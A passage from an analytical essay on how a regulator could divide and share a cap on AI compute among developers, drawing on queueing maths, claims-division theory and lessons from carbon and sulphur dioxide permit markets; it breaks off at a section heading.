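The same model gives the size of this effect. For a quota of q, let z = (q − mean) ÷ s. An operator's average unmet demand is s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. For a shared limit, s√n and z√n replace s and z. With nine operators whose demands are independent and average 100 each:

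| Quota for each | Limit | Average slack | Stranded quota | Surplus | Stranded share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1,170 | 292.5 | 22.5 | 270.0 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 900 | 107.7 | 71.8 | 35.9 | 8.0% |
| 85 | 765 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 2.6 | 6.6% |
| 70 | 630 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 3.6% |
| 40 | 360 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.6% |

Operators leave little of a tight limit unused, but nearly all of that is stranded. As the limit loosens, the unused amount becomes large and nearly all of it is surplus. At a quota of 70, for example, the operators together want 900 units and use about 607 of the 630 allowed. Pooling would let them use all 630, but the limit itself would still leave them 270 short.

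All of this assumes that the regulator judges each operator's average demand correctly. Misjudged quotas can leave far more of the limit unused than uncertainty does. In the three-operator example in the first section, 17% of the limit went unused even with no uncertainty.

### The compute shortage of 2026

In the spring of 2026, frontier developers came close to all being short of compute. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article from April, quotes OpenAI's finance chief saying that the company was giving up projects for lack of compute. OpenAI had scrapped its video app Sora partly to free up capacity. Anthropic was limiting customers' usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific Time on weekdays, and the hourly rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Google also ran short. Engadget's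 *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* reports that Google warned Meta about capacity limits in March and later agreed to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month.

In May, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had enough spare compute to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the site's capacity at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the 1.4 million that SpaceX had by mid-year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site's mix of chip types made it poorly suited to training SpaceXAI's Grok models, but Anthropic could use it to serve customers.

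If both companies had been at fixed quotas for the compute they use, Anthropic could not have taken this capacity without a transfer of quota. The amount of quota that would have gone unused depends on what SpaceXAI would otherwise have done with the chips. It might have used them inefficiently, in which case the deal would show only that Anthropic valued them more. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made large rental income attractive.

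By the end of the year, spare capacity was more common. In late November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s (*马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of start-ups that had rented too much. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, a Taiwanese summary of the coverage, adds that one well-known start-up was already reselling capacity.

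Prices give a mixed picture of whether demand had weakened overall. Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, reports that rents for Nvidia's B300 chips have fallen 24% since mid-October. The Taiwanese article, citing TechCrunch, describes rents as fairly stable across several indexes, which suggests that the problem was who held the compute rather than total demand. However, most of that data comes from specialist cloud companies rather than the giants that dominate the market. OpenAI's Sam Altman also thought that supply still lagged behind demand in the short term, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

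The spring therefore looks mostly like a shared shortage, with one large exception, while the autumn looks more like a market where some operators were short and others had too much. Fixed quotas near the level of current use would have left more quota unused in the autumn. A limit strict enough to slow AI substantially would instead leave nearly everyone short. Even a limit that starts near current demand could reach that point quickly. If demand grows fourfold a year and the limit stays fixed, the limit covers only a quarter of demand after twelve months. The amount of unused quota would then be largest at the start and shrink as demand outgrew the limit, unless some operators' businesses were declining while the others grew.

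### Training runs that do not fit

Quota can be stranded even when every operator wants more than its quota, if operators need compute in large blocks. Suppose three operators have quotas of 300 and each wants to do two training runs of 200. Each has room for only one run, so together they complete three and leave 300 units idle. A shared limit of 900 would have room for four runs, with 100 units left over. The formula from the first section treats compute as divisible, so it would count all 300 idle units as stranded, but pooling can recover only 200.

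A limit divided into n quotas of q allows n × ⌊q/r⌋ runs of size r, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the operators share the limit instead, it allows ⌊nq/r⌋. Dividing the limit can leave all of it unused, as when nine operators each have a quota of 100 and a run needs 101. None of them can train anything, but a shared limit of 900 would allow eight runs.

A leftover too small for one more run matters less when runs are small compared with quotas. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for a Llama 4 model it never released, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Meta's AI lab had an estimated 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about a million a year later, so the run took up between 3% and 13% of its compute. At those ratios, the leftover is a minor loss. It would matter more to a start-up with 20,000 chips or a large developer under a much stricter limit.

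Developers can also adapt by training a smaller model, spreading a run over two quarters, or using the leftover units to serve customers, since inference jobs are much smaller than training runs. Under a limit on training alone, developers couldn't use the leftover units for inference, so more would go unused than under a limit on all AI compute.

When a quota is measured in chips, transferring the unused part may not create a usable block. Three operators in different cities with 2,000 spare chips each do not have a 6,000-chip training cluster. According to IT之家, Elon Musk said in November that rents were rising for large, coherent clusters suited to training and falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips. He sells compute and so has an interest in the first claim, but SpaceX had just cut its prices for small clusters, which supports the second. Permits measured in FLOP avoid this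 problem because a developer that buys 100 units from each of two others can use them all on its own hardware.

### Quota that expires

Training often comes in bursts. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* describes companies that use a cluster heavily for a few weeks and then leave it largely idle until the next training cycle. It is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, a compute marketplace that profits from renting out such idle capacity. A server broker cited by 聯合新聞網 independently expected AI companies to rent out their clusters when they were not training new models.

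In a simple example, four operators each have a quota of 100 units a quarter. Each wants 280 units in the one quarter of the year when it trains a model and 40 in each of the others, so its annual demand equals its annual quota of 400. If unused units expire every quarter, though, each operator uses only 40 + 40 + 40 + 100 = 220 units and loses the other 180, or 45% of its annual quota.

The fix depends on whether the operators' bursts coincide. If each operator trains in a different quarter, total demand is always 280 + 3 × 40 = 400 units, so sharing the limit within each quarter recovers all the unused quota. Sharing doesn't help if all four train in the last quarter, because they want only 160 of the 400 available units in each of the first three quarters and then 1,120 in the fourth. An annual quota would meet all of that demand, but fourth-quarter use would be 2.8 times the quarterly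 limit.

A longer accounting period also helps with ordinary fluctuations, because good and bad quarters partly cancel just as operators do. For the nine operators from the earlier example, with demand independent from one quarter to the next, average unmet demand over a year is:

| | Separate quotas | Shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Units expire each quarter | 430.9 (12% of the annual limit) | 143.6 (4%) |
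| Units last the whole year | 215.4 (6%) | 71.8 (2%) |

Moving from quarterly to annual accounts halves unmet demand in either column. These figures assume that an operator abandons any work it cannot do within the period. If the work can wait until the next quarter, short periods delay it more than they prevent it. Annual accounts would do little for an operator whose demand stays above its quota all year.

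Growth alone can leave quota unused when quotas cover short periods. If demand grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 41% each quarter. Suppose a regulator predicts an operator's annual demand perfectly but divides it into four equal quarterly quotas. The operator will have too much in the first half of the year and too little in the second, and about 17% of the year's quota will expire. Trading within the quarter would not help if other operators were growing at the same rate, because they would all have spare units at the same time. Letting operators carry units over to the next quarter would help, and so would setting quotas that grow each quarter.

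AI companies already give their customers quotas that cover short periods. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that the coding tool Windsurf switched to daily and weekly quotas in March 2026, and that Anthropic temporarily doubled the usage it allowed customers at off-peak times. Short periods suit these companies because unused server time can't be saved for later. That reason doesn't apply to a regulator concerned with total AI compute, but a regulator concerned with sudden bursts of progress has another reason to make quota expire quickly, because a developer could save up an annual quota and use it all on a single very large run.

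### What a real estimate would need

Public data give a rough picture of how much compute the leading developers have, but not of how much each would use without a limit. As a crude test, suppose a regulator at the end of 2024 had exactly predicted the total compute five developers would have a year later, and had divided that total in proportion to what each already held. The holdings below are Epoch AI's median estimates, in thousands of H100-equivalents, and the quotas are calculated from them.

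| Developer | Held at end of 2024 | Held at end of 2025 | Quota for end of 2025 | Short (−) or spare (+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 | 1,611 | −129 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 877 | −313 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 | 1,762 | +182 |
| Meta's AI lab | 248 | 996 | 1,040 | +44 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 635 | 852 | +217 |

If each developer wanted as much compute as it held at the end of 2025, fixed quotas would have left about 440,000 H100-equivalents unused, or 7% of the total. Its closeness to the 8% in the first worked example is a coincidence. Epoch AI's ranges are wide (its 90% interval for Google DeepMind in 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000), and errors that large could produce a mismatch of this size by themselves. Holdings are also a poor measure of demand. Anthropic was short of compute a few months later, so it probably wanted more than it had, and Epoch AI doesn't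 model how much of each fleet was in use.

An operator with idle chips may still want to use them. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, reports that Amazon kept some Nvidia equipment in warehouses because its data centres lacked the electricity to run it. Under a quota on computation, Amazon would leave part of its quota unused until the power arrived, and another operator with power could use that part in the meantime. Under a quota on chips owned, the stored chips would count against Amazon's quota, so that quota would be recorded as used even though the chips were idle.

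A proper estimate would need several years of figures from each developer, at least quarterly:

- the compute it planned to use and what it then used, to measure forecast errors and how far they coincide across companies
- the requests it turned down or postponed for lack of compute, both from customers and from its own researchers
- the size, timing and flexibility of its training runs
- what it would have paid for more compute, since demand at $2 an hour is not demand at $10

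Most of this information is commercially sensitive, and operators have an incentive to overstate their demand. A regulator would benefit from collecting the figures before the limit takes effect, because once an operator reaches its quota, its logs no longer record how much more it wanted.

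## How can the first quotas be set?

A regulator dividing a limit for the first time needs a rule that sets each operator's quota based on something the regulator can observe, such as past use or a bid. The rule gives operators a reason to increase whatever it counts.

| Rule | What sets the quota | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The number of operators | Counting as several operators |
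| Past use ("grandfathering") | Compute used in a base period | Heavy use before the limit starts |
| Installed capacity | Chips owned on a set date | Building or buying early |
| Output benchmark | Output, times a standard amount of compute per unit of output | Producing more with less compute |
| Population or need | Number of people, or a case made to the regulator | Size, or a persuasive case |
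| Safety record | Evaluations of the operator's safeguards | Better safeguards, and skill at passing evaluations |
| Auction | Bids | Willingness and ability to pay |

Equal shares require the least information. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries the same basic cap, whatever their population. But suppose operators A, B and C from the first section still wanted 450, 300 and 120 units and had to share 600. Equal shares of 200 would leave C with 80 units it didn't want while A and B ran short. To avoid this, the regulator could ask each operator how much it wants before dividing the total.

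### Dividing 600 units among claims of 870

Economists call this a claims problem, and three common solutions give quite different results:

| Operator | Claim | Proportional division | Constrained equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 310 | 240 | 360 |
| B | 300 | 207 | 240 | 210 |
| C | 120 | 83 | 120 | 30 |
| Total | 870 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Proportional division gives every operator the same fraction of its claim, here 69%. Constrained equal awards gives each operator the same amount, except that none gets more than it claimed. The regulator can start by giving each operator 200, then split the 80 that C didn't claim between A and B. Equal losses divides the shortfall of 270 equally, so each operator gets 90 less than it claimed.

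If operators make honest claims, none of these methods leaves quota unused, because no operator gets more than it wants. The dispute is over who bears the shortage. B and C get the most under equal awards, while A gets the most under equal losses, which leaves C with a quarter of its claim.

### Why operators overclaim

Now suppose A still wants 450 units but claims 900:

| Operator | Proportional division | Constrained equal awards | Equal losses |
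|---|---|---|---|
| A | 409 | 240 | 600 |
| B | 136 | 240 | 0 |
| C | 55 | 120 | 0 |

Under proportional division, A gains 99 units at the expense of B and C. The result is even worse under equal losses, which cuts A's and B's claims by 300 each and C's by its full 120, leaving A with the entire limit. A can use only 450 of those units, so 150 go unused while B and C get nothing.

B and C would probably respond by exaggerating too. If all three operators double their claims, proportional division gives them the same quotas as honest claims would, but the regulator no longer knows how much anyone wants. If they exaggerate by different factors, the operator that exaggerates least gets a smaller quota than it would if all three were honest.

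Equal awards avoids this problem. A's quota stays at 240 for any claim above 240, and a lower claim would only reduce it. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proves that only one rule is efficient, ignores who the claimants are, and lets no claimant do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In a shortage, this rule, which Sprumont calls the uniform allocation rule, is the same as constrained equal awards. Each operator receives the smaller of its claim and a common ceiling λ, which the regulator chooses so that the quotas add up to the limit. Here λ is 240.

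The proof first shows that under any efficient rule that doesn't reward misreporting, a claimant's share can depend only on its preferred amount and on two bounds set by the other claims. The claimant receives its preferred amount if that lies between the bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise. If the rule also treats claimants alike, the bounds are set the same way for everyone, and since the shares must add up to the total, only one rule meets all these conditions.

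Dropping any of the three properties allows other rules. Fixed equal shares give nobody a reason to lie, but they waste quota. Proportional division is efficient, but operators can manipulate it. A queue, in which the first operator takes all it wants and the next chooses from what remains, is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie, but somebody has to decide who goes first.

Sprumont assumes a fixed total, a perfectly divisible good and "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that each claimant has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share is from that amount in either direction. Large training runs don't fit the assumption about preferences well, since an operator whose run needs 300 units may get no more use out of 240 than out of 100. Massó and Neme, in *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, identify how far that assumption can be relaxed before no rule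 combines efficiency, honest reporting and a strong form of equal treatment.

If C can resell quota, it wants more than 120 units, because it can make money on every unit above that. Every operator then wants as much as it can get, and the uniform rule gives each of them 200. Nobody gains by lying, but the claims no longer show who needs compute.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of claimants. If A splits into two companies that claim 225 each, the ceiling falls to 160 and they together receive 320 instead of A's original 240. A regulator using equal awards would therefore have to count subsidiaries as part of their parent company and keep checking which companies own which.

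### Past use and the base year

A regulator can avoid relying on operators' claims by dividing the limit according to what they used in some earlier period. In the simplest version, which Bornstein and Bedi describe for carbon markets, each company's quota is its past emissions multiplied by a factor below one. An operator that knows the base year in advance can still inflate its quota by using more that year.

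Suppose three operators each use 300 units a year, and the regulator announces that this year's use will determine how it divides a limit of 900 units from next year. If one operator runs an extra 300 units of low-value work, its share of total use rises from a third to a half, and its quota from 300 to 450. If all three do the same, each still gets 300, but together they use 1,800 units this year instead of 900, so the announcement has doubled the use that the regulator wanted to limit.

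Basing quotas on installed capacity gives operators a reason to rush to build before the limit starts, and the extra chips will still be there afterwards. It would also favour places where construction is quick. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would already cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices. If only capacity installed by a deadline counted, the owner of a late data centre would also get a smaller quota.

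Choosing a base year that has already ended prevents the rush, provided that companies didn't see the rule coming, but in a fast-growing industry the choice of year greatly affects each company's quota. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic's share of the compute held by five leading developers rose from 14% at the end of 2024 to 19% a year later, while SpaceXAI's fell from 14% to 10%. Moving the base date from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 would therefore raise Anthropic's quota by about a third and cut SpaceXAI's by about a quarter. Averaging over several years would make a last-minute rush less rewarding, but would also give more weight to the period before the fastest-growing companies expanded.

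Updating the base every year would keep quotas closer to current demand, but it would penalise operators for leaving quota unused. Suppose C has a quota of 300 and needs only 120. If next year's quota depends on this year's use, C has a reason to run 180 units of pointless computation. The regulator would then see no unused quota, and A would still be short. A fixed base avoids this because C's future quota doesn't depend on what it does now.

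#### Operators with no past

A fixed base gives nothing to a company that didn't exist in the base year. SpaceXAI began as xAI in 2023, so a division based on use in 2022 would have given it no quota, although by the end of 2024 it had about as much compute as Anthropic. A fixed base can also leave quota with a company that has since shrunk or closed, unless the rules specify when it must give the quota back.

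A regulator can hold back a reserve for newcomers, as European governments did in their carbon market, but it then has to guess how many will arrive. If it sets aside 90 units out of 900 and nobody applies, those units go unused while existing operators have too little. If several newcomers apply at once, the reserve may run out, leaving some without an allocation. Releasing the remainder at the end of each period would recover some of the unused quota, though perhaps too late for operators to plan a large training run around it.

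### The first quotas in the EU carbon market

The European Union had to set quotas before it had good data. Its Emissions Trading System began in 2005 with a three-year trial phase, in which each country drew up a plan, lobbied over by industry, for dividing permits to emit carbon dioxide among its power stations and factories. The European Commission wanted each country's total to be lower than its emissions would have been without the system, but this depended on forecasts that governments could dispute. The Commission cut the totals in 14 of the 25 plans, by about 5% of the overall cap, but still allowed too many permits. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, attributes the excess to governments using estimates of companies' emissions instead of historical measurements.

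The UK's National Audit Office (2012) reports that the cap for the whole trial phase was 6,542 million tonnes and verified emissions were 6,093 million. Emissions were therefore 449 million tonnes, or about 7%, below the cap. Only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the UK emitted more than their allocations.

The permit price collapsed when companies learned how many permits were spare. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes how the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced on 25 April 2006 that their emissions had been 7% and 15% below their allocations. Similar news from other countries followed, and in four days the price fell from €29.20 to €13.35. According to Ifri, a French research institute, it later fell below €1 and in 2007 settled at less than 20 cents. Most companies could not carry permits over into the next phase, so spare permits were almost worthless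 by the end.

A surplus doesn't prove that governments issued too many permits. Ellerman and Buchner find that installations received permits for 81.3 million more tonnes than they emitted in 2005, a surplus of 3.9% of the allocation. They point out that a factory may have permits left because it cut its emissions in order to sell them, or because it produced less than expected. They reserve the term "over-allocation" for permits beyond what emissions would have been without the scheme. Their clearest example is Lithuania, where emissions were about half the allocation and only three installations were short of permits, but even there they can't say how much of the excess was over-allocation. A regulator would have the same difficulty telling whether AI quota went unused because the baseline was inflated, algorithms improved, or sales were poor that year.

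The 2005 figures also show how badly the division matched demand. Some installations emitted about 180 million tonnes more than their allocation, while others had about 250 million tonnes to spare. Without trading or borrowing from the next year, about 180 million tonnes of quota, or 8.6% of the year's allocation, would have been stranded if installations had otherwise behaved the same way. Their behaviour would have differed slightly, since some factories cut emissions only because they could sell the permits. Installations in Britain as a group emitted 18% more than their allocation, even though the whole system had a surplus.

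#### What changed in later phases

For the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, the Commission reduced the national allocations. The National Audit Office warned that companies could weaken the new cap by using credits from emission-cutting projects elsewhere. If they used every credit the rules allowed, their emissions could be 7% higher than in 2005. According to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, the third phase, from 2013, had an overall EU cap and made auctioning the default, with 57% of permits auctioned. By then, governments could base the cap on verified emissions.

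An AI regulator could avoid part of the first mistake. Christoph argues in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, that compute is easier to count because cloud companies already log and bill for it by the hour. If a regulator could get these logs, it would have measurements of use from the start. Rapid growth would also use up a general surplus quickly. If demand grew fourfold a year under a fixed limit, a surplus as large as the EU's would be gone in about three weeks. But growth would not correct the division between operators, and an operator with a quota twice what it needed could keep spare units for much longer.

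### Benchmarks, safety records and auctions

The EU's carbon market and others still give away many permits, often according to a benchmark. A steelmaker's free permits depend on how much steel it makes and how much carbon dioxide an efficient producer would emit per tonne. Bornstein and Bedi report that California set its benchmarks at 90% of average efficiency, while others use the most efficient 10% in each product area. A clean producer receives more permits than it needs and a dirty one receives fewer, so both have a reason to improve.

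Benchmark quotas give companies permits for each unit of output, such as a tonne of steel, but AI has no obvious equivalent unit. Bornstein and Bedi would count FLOP as the output and set a standard for power per FLOP, which encourages efficient chips but gives more permits to companies that compute more. To limit compute itself, a regulator would need to count something else, such as questions answered. But one question may take thousands of times as much computation as another, and companies could gain permits by answering many easy ones. Research has no comparable output to count. Benchmark quotas also don't automatically add up to the limit, so the regulator would have to scale them all down when output grows.

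Christoph proposes a fixed total of permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs, with a multiplier, based on independent safety evaluations, that sets how many permits a developer needs per unit of compute. If a developer with strong safeguards had a multiplier of 0.8 and one with weak safeguards had 1.5, 300 permits would allow the first 375 units and the second 200. Good safeguards would then be worth money. However, the total compute allowed would vary with the multipliers, and 900 permits could allow as much as 1,125 units if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8. Companies would also gain a lot from favourable evaluations, which is a strong reason to doubt that evaluations would stay as informative as they were before quotas depended on them.

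In an auction, an operator that overstates its demand has to pay for the extra quota. Newcomers can bid without any record of past use, and the regulator can see from the price how badly operators want more. Plan A would auction permits for both chips and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the plan's statement that permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". The paper compares the plan to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. It adds that the charge would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies pay before they build, but that ownership of the chips and robots would remain concentrated.

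An auction favours whoever can raise the most money, and a leading developer might buy more quota than it needs to keep it from competitors. Telecoms regulators have dealt with a similar risk by capping how much radio spectrum one company may hold. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the damage language models can do, reports that some antitrust scholars want compute quotas modelled on these caps. Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away rather than auction them, because they expect that AI companies that had to buy permits would move to countries without a limit. That argument is strongest when only one country has a limit and weakens as more countries join.

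### Three views of a fair division

Even if operators can later sell quota to whoever values it most, the first division determines who pays and who gets paid. Leading developers, new entrants and countries with little compute have different reasons for wanting a larger share.

Leading developers can argue for larger first quotas because many people already use their products. Bornstein and Bedi think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a small company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI would have to turn users away. The developers also bought their chips before any limit existed, and may feel entitled to use them. These are good reasons to protect services that people already rely on, but much weaker reasons to let developers keep the same share permanently if the limit grows, since nobody yet depends on the additional compute.

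Entrants see a rule that bases quotas on past use as turning a head start into a legal right. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that competing at the frontier already takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Under such a rule, entrants would also need to buy quota from the companies they hope to overtake. Some entrants are countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models by combining their computing capacity, although keeping up would probably take much more investment. If quotas were based on use in a year before they had done so, these countries would have little quota to combine.

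A regulator could meet some of the entrants' demands by giving quota to public computing programmes, which would share it among users too small to hold their own. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two such programmes, the proposed US National AI Research Resource and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers in Europe and now offers some of their capacity for AI training. Users don't govern either programme, so officials would still choose which entrants get compute.

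*LLM Harms* reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI compute, and that critics in poorer countries complain of "digital colonialism", in which their data goes to richer countries to train models and they then rent computing power back at high prices. Under a limit of 900 units, dividing by past use or capacity would give Africa fewer than 9 units. Dividing by population would give it about 170, because nearly a fifth of the world's people live there.

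African operators could not use 170 units at first, because they don't have the chips. If the rules forbade transfers, most of this quota would go unused. If the rules allowed them, African countries could sell or lease it to operators elsewhere and spend the money on data centres, but richer countries would have to pay them large sums every year. Christoph suggests a more modest transfer, using auction revenue to help countries pay for audits, safety evaluations and other public goods that they lack. Richer countries might accept that more easily, but poorer ones would receive a grant instead of the quota they would have a right to under the population rule.

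The countries with the most compute are also likely to write the rules. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make the United States and China the initial members of its governing council. The council could later admit other states, which, according to the draft, would probably have significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

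## How can a regulator let operators share unused quota?

Operators' demand will stop matching their first quotas, however well the regulator sets them. The regulator can let operators sell quota to each other or shift it between periods. It can also keep part of the limit in a central reserve, or take back quota that operators leave idle. Economists have studied sales most closely, partly because they can create value even when every operator would use its full quota.

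### Trading when every unit is in use

Suppose operators D and E each have a quota of 300 units and use all of it. An operator's marginal value is what one more unit is worth to it. At x units, D's marginal value is 10 − 0.01x and E's is 6 − 0.01x. At 300 units, one more unit is therefore worth 7 to D and 3 to E, so both gain if E sells D a unit at any price between 3 and 7.

After E has sold t units, D's marginal value is 7 − 0.01t and E's is 3 + 0.01t. Both equal 5 when t is 200, so in a competitive market E sells 200 units at a price of 5. D ends with 500 units and E with 100. The gap between their marginal values narrows steadily from 4 to 0 over those 200 units, so the total gain is ½ × 4 × 200 = 400. D pays 1,000 for units worth 1,200 to it, and E receives 1,000 for units worth 800 to it.

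Total use is 600 units before and after the trade, and no quota goes unused in either case. The trade still raises the value of the two operators' computing by 400, about a tenth of the 3,900 it was worth without trade.

The initial quotas affect how much each operator pays or receives, but not how many units it ends up with. If the regulator had given D all 600 units, E would have bought 100 from D at a price of 5 each, paying 500 in total. If E had started with all 600, D would have bought 500 at the same price, paying 2,500. In either case, D would still end up with 500 units and E with 100.

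Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, established that when pollution permits are traded in a competitive market, their final allocation does not depend on the initial one. The economist Robert Stavins, in a later article for Grist, calls this "an extremely important political property". A government can hand out initial quotas in whatever way wins enough support, and trading will still move them to the operators that value them most.

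### What a trade costs

Montgomery's result assumes that trading is free. Stavins (1995), in *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control*, points out that traders have to find each other, bargain and pay lawyers or brokers, and that the authorities have to monitor the trades. If trading costs D and E 1 per unit, they stop after 150 units, when the gap between their marginal values has narrowed to 1. They spend 150 on trading and forgo another 25 by not trading the last 50 units, so the gain falls from 400 to 225.

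The initial quotas may now affect the final allocation, depending on how the cost of a trade changes with its size. The table compares quotas of 300 each for D and E with quotas of 200 for D and 400 for E.

| Cost of trading one more unit, after t units | D's final use if its quota is 300 | D's final use if its quota is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.01t (rising) | 433 | 400 |
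| 1 − 0.002t (falling) | 467 | 478 |

If the cost of trading each extra unit of quota is constant, operators trade less, but the first division doesn't affect the final one, at least while D remains the buyer. If that cost rises with the size of the deal, a poor first division is harder to correct. If it falls, for instance because brokers give discounts on large orders, a worse first division leads to a better final one. Stavins thinks rising costs are less likely because traders could split a large deal into small ones, though high fixed costs for each deal would discourage that.

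Paperwork has made a large difference to how well trading works. Stavins reports that administrative requirements eliminated nearly all the potential gains from trading water-pollution permits on Wisconsin's Fox River. In the 1980s, American refineries traded heavily in rights to put lead in petrol. That market had few such requirements, and the refineries already did business with each other. In the New Jersey Pinelands, where landowners could trade development rights, the government provided free brokers.

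Stavins therefore advises governments not to require approval before each trade. An AI regulator might find that hard to accept, because it would want to know who was about to receive a large amount of compute. It could instead approve buyers once a year and let them trade freely up to a set amount, so that most of the approval work would be done before any individual trade.

### When there are few traders

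Montgomery's introduction cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's concern that if each polluter had to deal separately with each person it harmed, every market would have only one buyer and one seller, with no competition to set the price. A common permit that anyone can buy avoids this problem when there are many traders, but frontier AI has only a handful of large developers.

Suppose D is one large developer, and E now stands for many small operators that accept whatever price the market offers. D knows that buying more will raise the price of every unit it buys, so it stops at 133 units and pays 4.33 for each. Its gain rises from 200 to 267, but the small operators' gain falls from 200 to 89, so the total falls from 400 to 356.

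Hahn (1981) compared competitive permit markets with ones where a firm has market power. His 1984 paper *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* shows that the first allocation matters again when a firm has such power. If D starts with 300 units, it ends with 433. If it starts with all 600, it sells only 67, to keep the price high, and ends with 533. It ends with the efficient 500 only if the regulator gives it 500 at the start, but a regulator that knew this number would have much less need for a market.

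A developer may also refuse to sell to a competitor at any ordinary price. If it has 100 spare units with a market price of 5 each, it gives up 500 by hoarding them. Hoarding is worthwhile if the developer expects the competitor to use the units for a product that would take more than 500 of the developer's business. The units then go unused even though the rules allow the sale. A buyer also has a reason to stay out of the market, because others would learn from a large order that it is planning a large training run.

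An anonymous auction would help with both problems, although with five bidders the sellers could often guess who had won.

Stavins concludes that governments should be least confident in permit trading where markets are likely to be thin, with few trades. He also notes that if nobody trades, a trading system costs no more than a uniform standard, apart from administration. Similarly, letting five developers trade quota may achieve little, but banning trade would not recover any more of the unused quota.

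### What sulphur dioxide trading saved

The best-studied permit market covers sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act gave power companies free permits to emit it. According to the economist Dallas Burtraw, each plant's share depended on how much fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues, in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, compared the compliance costs of 761 coal-fired generating units in 2002 with what the same units would have spent under a uniform performance standard with the same total emissions. They estimated that the permit system saved $200 million, in 1995 dollars. A performance standard already lets each plant choose its own method, so this figure measures only the benefit of letting some plants cut more than others.

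Trading also changed where the pollution went, because a permit covered the same quantity of sulphur dioxide wherever a plant used it. The health damage was $170 million lower than under the uniform standard. But in an earlier working paper, Chan and colleagues also compare trading with a case in which each unit emitted only what was covered by its own permits for the year and any saved permits it drew on. Compared with that case, trading raised health damage by $2.4 billion, in 2000 dollars, because permits had moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the east, where more people lived downwind.

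The $2.4 billion and the $200 million have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other would not give a net result. But they show that a market can save money and still increase harm if permits are interchangeable when the harm per unit differs. The same could happen with AI quota if a unit is more dangerous when used by some operators than by others.

The savings figures do not carry over to AI. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Cropper, Carlson and colleagues, 2000) used plant data to estimate what it cost each plant to cut another ton. Nobody has published comparable curves for what compute is worth to AI developers, and the straight lines for D and E are assumptions.

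### Saving and borrowing

A regulator can let operators save unused quota and use it later. Saving needs no trading partner or price, so it works even in a market with only five developers. It also reduces the quota lost to bursts of training and to quarterly expiry.

However, saving lets operators concentrate their use in one quarter. An operator with a quota of 100 units a quarter that saves 50 in each of four quarters can use 300 in the fifth. If nine operators do this together, they use 2,700 units in a quarter with a limit of 900, although their total over the five quarters is the permitted 4,500. Saved units also achieve more as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves each year, 100 units saved for a year can achieve what would have taken 200 when they were saved.

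A regulator could cap savings at, say, one quarter's quota, which would limit each operator to 200 units in any quarter, or it could reduce saved units by 10% each quarter. Under both rules, operators would still lose some of their unused quota, which saving was supposed to prevent. The right balance depends on whether the limit is meant to restrain the total or to prevent sudden jumps.

Borrowing lets an operator use part of next quarter's quota now. It suits a developer that is two weeks from finishing a training run when its quota runs out. But the next quarter, the developer has too little quota left to serve its customers. The regulator then has to cut off a service that people rely on or forgive the debt, and if it forgives one debt, others will expect the same. A developer that goes bankrupt may never repay, which would leave total use permanently above the limit.

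Developers in a race also have a strong reason to borrow as much as they can, because being first may be worth more to them than anything they could do with the quota later. A regulator could charge interest, so that an operator that borrows 50 units returns 55, and limit loans to a small share of each quota. The rules for saving should be looser than those for borrowing, because an operator that saves too much has only used less compute than it was allowed.

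### A central reserve

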